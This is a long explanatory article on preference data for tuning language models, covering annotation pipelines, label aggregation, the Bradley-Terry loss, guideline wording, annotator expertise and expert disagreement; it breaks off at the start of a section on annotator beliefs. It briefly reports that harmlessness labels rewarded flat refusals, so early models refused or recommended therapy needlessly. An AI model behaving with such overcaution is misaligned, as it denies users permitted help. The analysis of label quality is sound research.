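# Human Annotator Reliability, Disagreement and the Quality of Preference Data

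## How a preference label is produced and used

Preference data are records of people choosing between two responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt. The prompt is a request together with any conversation before it. Developers use preference data to tune a model, which means adjusting one that already writes fluent text so that it writes the kind of text people want. A prompt and its two candidate responses form a preference pair. An annotator is a person, paid or volunteer, who judges such pairs, and a preference label is the choice one annotator records on one pair.

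Developers use preference labels to train a language model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model on the labels to score responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Either way, developers ask people to choose between answers because choosing is easier than writing. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, points out that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it.

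Automatic checks now provide the training signal for much of mathematics and programming, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that such checks cannot determine whether a story is engaging. Leading developers still use human labels for such judgments. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and Google (2026) includes human-preference data in its summary of Gemini's training data.

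### From a prompt to a recorded choice

Most developers do not disclose how they collect and process preference data. Lambert calls this work the most opaque part of tuning a modern model and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best public exceptions. Their documentation covers every step from prompt to trained model, but one company's figures may not hold for others.

The developer first samples prompts. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 pairs, Wang and colleagues drew on ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They stratified general and scientific prompts by topic and complexity, and code and multilingual prompts by language. The developer then generates responses. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and had two different ones answer each prompt. Many prompts contain a conversation of several turns, up to 2,000 words, but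 annotators judge only the last reply. Automated and manual filters removed tasks with unsafe content, such as profanity, illegal material or personal details.

A vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators for a model developer, then assigns the pairs. Scale AI handled the general, scientific and code pairs, and a second vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual ones. Together they engaged more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Developer and vendor agree beforehand on the guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as a better response. In the typical contract Lambert describes, the data costs about $500,000 and arrives in several batches, and the buyer discards much of the first batches while goals and methods are still being settled.

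The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels from Scale AI cluster around a clear preference for one response or the other, while those from Translated cluster around no preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. But the multilingual prompts came from an older collection and may have been easier, with smaller differences between the two responses, so the comparison cannot isolate the vendor's effect.

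Three to five annotators judge each pair of responses independently. They rate one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the dataset stores this as a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They cannot choose a tie, so the scale has no zero. Their only other option is to state that neither response is valid. Suppose five annotators rate the same pair +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1. Three of them find the second response slightly better, and two find the first slightly better.

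### What the checks remove

Several labels on one pair have to become a single label before ordinary training can use them. This step is aggregation, and its most common form is the majority vote. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the account of an earlier NVIDIA dataset, use a more elaborate rule:

1. They leave out any label stating that neither response is valid.
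2. They keep the three labels that lie closest together and ignore the rest as outliers.
3. If those three still span more than two points, they drop the pair. Labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points.
4. They average the three labels and round to the nearest whole number. If the result is zero, the pair does not enter training.

The third step removed 10% of tasks and the fourth removed 22% of the rest, leaving 7,118 pairs. About 30% of the tasks annotators worked on therefore never reached the reward model. HelpSteer3-Preference follows nearly the same procedure but is stricter at the start, where a single "neither is valid" label removes the whole pair.

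The stated reason for the cuts is that a wide spread or an average near zero leaves it unclear which response people prefer, and such pairs might add noise. In the later paper, Wang and colleagues say a wide spread could mean that the task was overly subjective or that annotators missed something important. The rule treats these cases alike, although they are very different and subjectivity may not be a fault at all.

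It also handles close votes inconsistently. Three labels of −1, −1 and +1 average to about −0.3, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. In the five-person example, the three closest labels are all +1, so they average to +1 and the pair enters training with the same record as a unanimous one. Whether a narrowly split pair is kept can therefore depend on how many annotators saw it. This matters when reading the published agreement figures for the cleaned data, because Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after the outlying labels and doubtful pairs were removed.

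### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

The developer now trains a reward model on the surviving pairs. In the HelpSteer work this is an existing language model with 70 billion parameters, plus one added layer that converts its internal representation at the end of a response into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins:

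P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. Only the gap between them affects the probability that A is preferred, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 2.2 in favour of A gives 1 / (1 + 0.11), or about 90%, and the same gap in favour of B gives about 10%.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the current scores fit the recorded choices. For one pair it is

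loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.11 if the chosen response already leads by 2.2, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.31 if the rejected response leads by 2.2. The pressure to widen the gap equals one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice, so it is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the last. A mistaken label on a pair that the model had ordered correctly therefore pushes the scores strongly in the wrong direction.

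This formula does not use the strength of a preference. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues tried including strength by multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. The gain is small, and in the 2025 paper several of the same researchers dismissed RewardBench as no longer relevant for comparing top reward models.

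### One pair with a 3-to-2 vote

Take the five-person pair again and keep only the majority label. The loss formula then contains one winner and one loser, exactly as it would after a 5-to-0 vote. The alternative is to keep all five labels and average their losses. The two calculations differ sharply once the score gap grows:

| Score gap in favour of the majority's choice | Probability the model gives that choice | Loss, majority label only | Average loss, all five labels |
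|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

With all five labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, where the model's probability for a response equals the 60% share of annotators who chose it. With only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a model that gives that response a probability of 98% scores better than one that gives it 60%, even though two of the five annotators rejected it.

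In practice, other pairs partly correct this. A reward model fits thousands of pairs at once, and if many of them resemble this one, some panels of five will return the opposite majority and hold the gap down. But where 60% of people favour one kind of response, a random panel of five gives that side the majority about 68% of the time, so a model fitted to majority labels would settle near 68% rather than 60%. Adding annotators to each panel to get better labels increases this exaggeration.

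### Training the language model

In RLHF, the language model repeatedly writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator sees these new responses, so the reward model extrapolates from the pairs that people judged.

Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and measured the result on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real users. The score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on the English-language subsets, but only to 69.8 with one trained on the multilingual subset. The multilingual reward model was more accurate on RM-Bench, a test of picking the better response (82.4% against 79.9%), but less accurate on JudgeBench, a similar test. The two runs also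 used different prompts, so the reward models may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result fits Lambert's warning that a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is "a proxy for a proxy", two steps removed from the behaviour of the final model, which is what developers care about.

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but computes the score from the language model itself. To score a response, it divides the probability that the model now gives the response by the probability that it gave before tuning, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant that the developer sets. To lower the loss, the model has to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a similar service without naming its algorithm. Customers supply prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred response,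 and the model learns to produce responses like the preferred ones more often and responses like the dispreferred ones less often. DPO needs one fewer model and one fewer training stage, but its loss still receives a single label, which doesn't record that the vote was 3 to 2.

### Three assumptions

Developers who use preference labels assume that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures that preference, and that, where annotators disagree, aggregation recovers the signal they share. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out these assumptions and argues that many annotations may not record preferences at all.

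The first assumption is doubtful when the material gives people no reason to prefer one response over another. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for model responses, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case from a group that the researchers had selected for inconsistency. It also concerns scores, and people may find it easier to be consistent when choosing between two concrete responses. But a form without a tie option would still collect a label from this person, and no one could tell from that label alone whether it reflected a considered preference.

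The second assumption can fail because annotators interpret "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each can apply their own interpretation consistently, so showing them the same pair twice will not reveal the difference. Their labels then record real preferences about something other than what the developer meant to measure.

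Aggregating labels works well if annotators are all trying to identify the same better response and sometimes make mistakes, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose instead that three of five annotators wanted a short answer and the other two wanted a thorough one. Then there is no common answer to recover, and the majority label shows only which preference was more common on that panel.

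Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet the conditions. They are more concerned about value-laden or ambiguous judgments, such as those about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They also consider the objection that a richer statistical model, e.g. a Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for the irregularities. They reply that a response with no preference behind it calls for different treatment from one that depends on how the question was put, and that extra noise parameters make the two harder to distinguish. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels on this basis produces a better reward model.

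## Writing the instructions and designing the answer form

When annotators interpret "helpful" differently, a developer can fix one interpretation for everyone or let annotators use their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call guidelines prescriptive if they set one standard for all annotators, and descriptive if they leave the judgement to each annotator. The right choice depends on the purpose. A company that moderates posts under a written policy needs prescriptive guidelines, while a researcher studying how opinions differ needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider it a mistake not to choose, because the labels then mix policy and opinion in unknown proportions.

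### How much to prescribe

Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement suggests that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines do not cover the case, and either fault can be fixed. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But no guidelines cover everything, and long ones take training to apply. The rules for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long. The people who write the guidelines also decide whose idea of "better" the model learns.

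Descriptive labels, like survey responses, show which items divide people, but they require a large sample. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a population's views on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five per pair. Sincere minority views are also hard to tell from careless clicks, and a majority vote discards the differences the developer set out to collect.

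To compare the approaches, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three equal groups, and all three labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
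| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who reported their personal feelings, and both groups disagreed about mostly the same posts. The annotators with the definition had probably fallen back on their own views. If the same is true of preference labels, a one-sentence definition of "helpful" will do little to make annotators apply a common standard. However, the experiment covered only one yes-or-no question, and comparing two long responses involves many more considerations. High agreement shows only that annotators applied the same rule, which may still be a bad one.

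### Two early datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a dataset, now known as HH-RLHF, whose annotators largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Each annotator talked to a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose one. The researchers hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking. Letting annotators decide suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define. It produced a usable assistant whose responses annotators preferred to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers advise caution about that result.

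The labels were noisy, however. Annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The instructions contained some firm rules, including a warning that the model often invented web addresses, yet annotators often preferred responses with broken links. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking. A rule has little effect if annotators lack the time or incentive to apply it, and about 80% of the data came from a platform that pays by the task.

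The wording of the question caused a more serious problem. For the harmlessness data, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response, which then continued the conversation. The labels showed which responses to avoid, but beyond the first turn they included no examples of a skilful reply to a dangerous request. A flat refusal was enough to score well, and many early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advise others to have annotators choose the best response instead. That approach also needs careful instructions, because some annotators in early trials were confused by having to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful response.

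OpenAI gave annotators more direction for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues report giving about 40 contractors training, detailed instructions for each task and a chat room for questions. Annotators had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 63%, which measures agreement between annotators and researchers on open-ended conversations.

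The OpenAI team also ranked its criteria, but the ranking changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because the researchers cared most about those. Prescriptive guidelines carry the risk that annotators will consistently apply a stated priority that isn't what the developer ultimately wants.

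Ouyang and colleagues also stopped asking annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how someone might use the response. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

### Measuring what annotators decide for themselves

Even detailed guidelines leave annotators some latitude. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude discretion, by analogy with the discretion of judges, and propose a way to measure it. They take a list of principles, such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty", and determine which response in a pair each principle favours, if either. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

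- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

When the principles agree on a pair, the annotator has no room for discretion, so the researchers call a choice against the principles arbitrary. If the principles agree on 200 pairs and an annotator goes against them on 50, the annotator's arbitrariness is 25%. When the principles conflict, the researchers count how often annotators side with each one and use the counts to rank the principles, with the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

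They applied 21 principles to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, annotators contradicted them 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and between 14% and 20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on the question annotators answered. Where the principles conflicted, HH-RLHF's annotators tended to side with those against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom with "be helpful" or "protect free speech", but they didn't side with any principle every time.

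The 28.9% is not an error rate, because Buyl and colleagues took the principles from a separate project and the annotators had not been working to them. GPT-4o, a language model, also decided which response each principle favoured, so the measure partly reflects disagreement with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o chose between the responses itself, it went against the consensus in under 1% of HH-RLHF cases, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

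The method may be more useful for testing a developer's own guidelines on a pilot batch, where it would identify pairs on which the rules conflict or give no answer. Adding rules leaves fewer pairs undecided but will probably create more conflicts.

### Rewriting a vague guideline

Suppose the guideline is "Choose the more helpful response", and a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A gives three correct steps in 40 words. Response B gives the same steps in 200 words, explains that hot water shrinks wool, and claims, without a source, that the method removes 95% of stains. Three annotators choose B because it is more thorough. Two choose A, one because it is quicker to use and the other because the 95% figure looks invented. All five followed the guideline, which does not cover length or unsupported claims.

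A prescriptive revision could read:

> Choose the response that better does what the user asked. If both do it equally well, choose the one with fewer false or unsupported claims, giving more weight to claims that could mislead the user. Count extra detail in a response's favour only if the user needs it. If the responses are still equal, mark the shorter one as slightly better.

With the new wording, annotators should choose A. An annotator could still argue that the warning about hot water makes B the better answer to the request, and if several do, the guideline needs an example that settles the point. The developer should test the new wording on different pairs and with new annotators, since the original five already know the intended answer.

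A descriptive project needs a different revision: "Imagine you had asked this question. Which response would you rather receive?" The project would then keep the three-to-two split as a finding rather than try to correct it.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues set priorities much like those in the prescriptive version. Annotators put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and use length and complexity of language mainly to separate otherwise equal responses. They also weigh mistakes by their effect instead of counting them. If the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response naming Spain with the wrong date and city beats one naming England with the right date and city.

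### What the answer form lets annotators record

The answer form limits what annotators can express, even when the guidelines are good. A forced choice can reveal weak preferences, but it also collects labels from people who have no preference. A tie option lets them say so, but it also lets annotators avoid difficult comparisons. HelpSteer3-Preference has no tie option and instructs annotators who consider two responses tied to mark the shorter one as slightly better. This makes labels more consistent, but it records ties as preferences for brevity, which a reward model may then learn.

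Anthropic's form had no tie button either. Annotators clicked near the middle of the scale if the responses were equally good or bad, and the researchers discarded the weakest preferences. This works much like a tie option, but it also discards some real but weak preferences.

A binary choice is quick, but a graded scale also records how strong the preference is. Bai and colleagues used strength only to decide which labels to discard, and gave the rest equal weight. Any further use of strength requires annotators to understand each grade in the same way. The HelpSteer3 guidelines link the three grades to the gap between two helpfulness scores, each out of 5: up to 1 point for "slightly better", 1 to 2 for "better" and 2 or more for "much better". These ranges overlap, so two annotators who see the same one-point gap can both follow the guidelines and still record different strengths.

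OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses at once instead of comparing each pair separately. This is far quicker, since ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. But pairs from one ranking are closely related, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

A "neither is valid" option is useful because a reward model learns only which response is better, so choosing between two terrible responses still rewards one of them. HelpSteer3 annotators could use it only for egregious faults, when both responses scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. They could also reject the prompt, for example if it asked for medical or legal advice or needed information from after July 2024. Rejecting these prompts spares annotators questions they may be unable to judge, but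 leaves the reward model without human judgements on those subjects.

Annotators also justified each preference in 10 to 50 words, starting with a set sentence that stated which response was better and by how much. A mismatch between this sentence and the recorded label would reveal a misclick. Justifications can also show whether annotators followed the guidelines. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found terms related to correctness in 49.4%, to clarity and coherence in 49.5%, and to length or detail in 31.2%. The last figure looks high for a criterion that usually shouldn't affect the choice directly. Annotators may have given length too much weight, but words such as "detailed" and "thorough" can also describe completeness. People may also give an acceptable reason for a choice they made on other grounds.

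Finally, annotators may favour whichever response appears first, so developers should randomise the order. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average label is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so there is almost no overall lean towards either position. The Code subset averages −0.128, a slight lean towards the first response. With 8,857 pairs, that is about six standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Annotators may have favoured the first response because of its position, or better models may have appeared first more often. Showing a sample of pairs in both orders would distinguish these explanations.

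### Two vendors using the same scale

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's labels peak near "better" in both directions, while Translated's peak near zero. This difference could come from vendor habit or from easier Multilingual prompts. Vendor habit is possible because the grades in the guidelines overlap, so one vendor could teach annotators to call a one-point gap "better" and another could teach them to call it "slightly better".

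Prompt difficulty is another plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that the ShareGPT conversations behind the Multilingual prompts date from before April 2023, when models were weaker, especially outside English, so users may have kept their requests simple. HelpSteer2-Preference, which also drew on ShareGPT, has a similar peak near zero.

The age of the collection cannot be the whole cause, because the Code subset's prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet its labels resemble those of the other Scale AI subsets. But code may produce clearer winners than ordinary conversation, for instance when one program works and the other fails. The vendor's effect can't be isolated either, because no two subsets have comparable prompts and different vendors, and the annotators' languages and countries changed along with the vendor.

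A developer could test whether vendor habit is the explanation by sending the same few hundred pairs to both vendors with identical guidelines. Whichever explanation is right, combining the two vendors' labels means the Multilingual subset loses a larger share of its data, because pairs whose labels average zero are left out of training.

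## Choosing annotators with enough expertise

Guidelines can put correctness first, but this only helps if annotators can recognise mistakes. People can often pick the better of two answers without being able to write either, but some errors are only noticeable to someone who could do the task. An annotator who has never written database code won't notice that a query leaves out half the records. Other errors can be found by anyone, but only by checking a source. An invented quotation or a wrong date looks much like a real one, and even a professor will miss it without looking it up.

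Specialists help with the first problem, but for the second, annotators also need time, access to sources and a reason to use them. Annotators who lack what they need to judge a pair will still choose a response, probably based on how clear, thorough or confident it seems, and no one will be able to tell this from the label.

### How confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a confident tone matters. They had language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, and used a hidden instruction to make some responses cautious and others authoritative. Annotators recruited online marked the errors in each response. The researchers then checked 300 responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of responses:

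| Style of response | Annotators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the annotators marked was real, these rates suggest they caught about one in five of the flawed responses in the ordinary style and one in eleven in the authoritative style. They were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid 60 pence per pair of responses and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time for searching.

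Hosking and colleagues checked annotators' attention by sometimes including a response to a different prompt. Annotators rated it lower than the other response over 97% of the time, so they were not simply careless. Passing an attention check is therefore weak evidence that someone can find factual errors. Annotators also marked more factual errors in these mismatched responses, although the researchers had asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their overall impression of a response seems to have affected their judgement of its facts.

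This makes a finding about HelpSteer2 harder to interpret. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that annotators' correctness ratings in that dataset agreed almost perfectly with their overall quality ratings. Correctness may have determined the overall rating, or annotators may have assumed that a response they liked was correct.

The 2023 experiment used only 300 responses across five styles, or about 60 per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing. They weren't specialists in the subjects, so the gap probably reflects more careful checking rather than greater expertise. The models are long out of date, and the error rates will not carry over to current ones.

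### Recruiting specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for the STEM subset, software engineering work experience for Code, and fluency in the language for Multilingual. The General subset had lower requirements. Annotators could search the web to check claims but could not use language model tools. For the original HelpSteer dataset, candidates also had to pass a training course and trial assignments, which test ability more directly than a degree does.

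The requirements changed where annotators were located as well as their level of skill. The United States accounted for 57% of annotators on General and 59% on STEM, but 25% on Code, where India accounted for 20% and Egypt for 15%.

General annotators did not label the same pairs as the specialists, so we can't tell from the dataset how much the specialists' expertise helped. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, among other things, for the high agreement between annotators. However, weighted kappa is almost the same for STEM (0.894) and General (0.896), even though General annotators had to meet less strict requirements. This comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers removed outlying labels and the pairs with the most disagreement before measuring agreement, and STEM prompts may be harder.

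A reward model trained only on the Code subset was right on 65.5% of the code questions in RM-Bench, compared with 63.1% for one trained on General and 68.5% for one trained on the smaller STEM subset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Code model did not do better because the guidelines asked software engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while RM-Bench tests only correctness. If they are right, the engineers' labels were poorly suited to that test even though the engineers were experienced and followed the guidelines.

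### Experts and general annotators on the same pairs

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, allows a direct comparison of expert and general annotators because each pair has labels from two of each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, 227 people took part, and the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, compared expert and general annotators on the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because these are the easier pairs, but the figure for the full dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how split votes are treated.

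These figures show that the groups differ, but not which one is right or whether expertise explains the difference. The two experts who judged the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. On MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons, Jha found that the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons. Those two knowledgeable groups differed almost as often as experts and general annotators did on MultiPref. A proper control would use a second pair of annotators from each group, which MultiPref lacks.

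How much the difference matters depends on how the labels are used. The experts' and general annotators' labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out. Jha expects a larger effect on reward models, which learn from individual pairs, but did not test this. Jha also had three language models judge the pairs, and they agreed with the general annotators 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. A developer who used a language model to check expert labels could therefore mark the experts down for differing from general annotators.

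Many of these disagreements may have little to do with expertise. In samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues found that errors played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while differences in length played a part in 38% and 44%. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Expertise doesn't help an annotator decide which length is better. But the samples leave out errors that all the annotators missed, because those errors gave them no reason to disagree, so missed errors may matter more than the percentages suggest.

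Expertise can make labels less representative of what users want. Zhang and colleagues also found that annotators disagreed over how technical a response should be. For example, a physicist may prefer an explanation of Schrödinger's cat that discusses the Copenhagen interpretation, which a user who has just heard of the cat may not follow. Guidelines can reduce this problem by having specialists use their expertise to judge the facts but judge the level of explanation from the user's position.

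### When psychiatrists disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree when rating responses to people with mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses by four language models to invented messages. They used eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their disagreements.

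Agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223 to 0.556.

The psychiatrists agreed least about whether responses made the limits of an AI system clear. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was −0.203, below the 0 expected by chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, including 96% of those that the most lenient psychiatrist scored 4.

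In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said that to score highly, a response had to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third emphasised culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they worked from different clinical frameworks, and that averaging their ratings produces a standard none of them holds.

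This explains the dispute about AI limits well, but the evidence for the other scales is weaker. Three people are too few to separate a clinical framework from personal strictness, and in an interview people may justify ratings they made for other reasons. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, yet they take the third psychiatrist's average harm scores of over 4.7 to mean that this psychiatrist saw more harm. If 5 was the best score, the psychiatrist saw less harm and held less consistent views than the researchers claim.

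The results may also overstate how much psychiatrists would disagree about preference pairs. The version of the intraclass correlation used here counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. But a psychiatrist who scores every response a point lower than a colleague could still prefer the same response in every pair.

According to the abstract, the experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, however, responses that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation (0.602 points) than those about suicidal thoughts (0.598). Responses about ADHD had the lowest (0.461). The differences are modest, but they give no reason to expect experts to agree more when the stakes are higher.

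### Clearer instructions or better annotators

A one-sentence guideline on whether a response must include a statement that it comes from an AI could settle the dispute about AI limits. The labels would then be more consistent, although one of the psychiatrists would still disagree with the rule.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) show in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that clearer instructions can substantially increase agreement between annotators. The three researchers, PhD students trained in political science, independently classified 100 texts from each of 14 published studies by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerned fiscal policy. On one study their alpha was only about 0.27. It rose to 0.64 on the same texts after they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Familiarity with the texts may have helped, but most of the recent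 language models they tested also agreed with the researchers more under the new instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues also compared themselves with 13 language models and 165 annotators recruited online, all using the same instructions. On the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. The online annotators agreed with the researchers less than the models did, but they did not necessarily make more mistakes, because the researchers' own labels were the standard of comparison and the researchers had prepared the instructions, with help from a language model. The online annotators also had no training or practice for the individual tasks, and the researchers caution that their study does not compare language models with trained expert annotators.

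Older evidence from specialist fields was less favourable to language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with those that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had agreed on. Four leading models without extended reasoning averaged 64% to 69% accuracy, but newer models have since replaced them.

### Screening annotators with test pairs

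Specialists are worth their higher cost when choosing the better response depends on something most annotators cannot check. When specialists disagree about what a good answer is, hiring more of them shows the extent of the disagreement more accurately but does not resolve it. The developer then has to set a policy in the guidelines or keep the different labels.

A degree is only a rough guide to whether someone can find errors, so it makes sense to test candidates on pairs from the field they will work in:

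1. Collect about 60 pairs in which one response contains a serious error. Confirm each error by running the code, redoing the calculation or consulting a reliable source.
2. Make the flawed response sound more confident in half the pairs and less confident in the other half. Balance length and position too, so that candidates cannot pass by relying on style.
3. Try the pairs on a few established specialists and a few general annotators. Remove pairs on which the specialists disagree for reasons of taste or professional approach, since these would favour candidates who think like the person who wrote the test. If the general annotators do equally well on the rest, the project may not need specialists.
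4. Give each candidate 40 of the remaining pairs, with the time limits and search rules of the real work. Count an answer as correct only if the candidate identifies the error.
5. Set the pass mark according to which mistakes matter more. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 15, someone who is right 75% of the time still passes about 62% of the time. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 34, that falls to 10%, while someone who is right 90% of the time passes about 90% of the time.
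6. Add new test pairs to the paid work without identifying them. Candidates may share the answers to the entry test, and someone who checked sources to get the job may stop doing so afterwards.

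## Annotators' identity, beliefs and culture, and their effect on trained models

Two annotators can both be good at finding errors and still prefer different responses because their backgrounds or views differ. A developer therefore needs to know whether annotators' backgrounds or beliefs predict their labels, and whether a different annotator pool (all the people who label a dataset) would produce a noticeably different model. Most of the evidence comes from ratings of toxic or unsafe text. Differences between groups may be smaller for ordinary requests, such as how to clean a jumper.

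### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 online posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five used African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their background, their politics and seven attitudes, such as whether they thought hate speech does harm.

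For the anti-Black posts, beliefs were much more closely related to ratings than gender or race:

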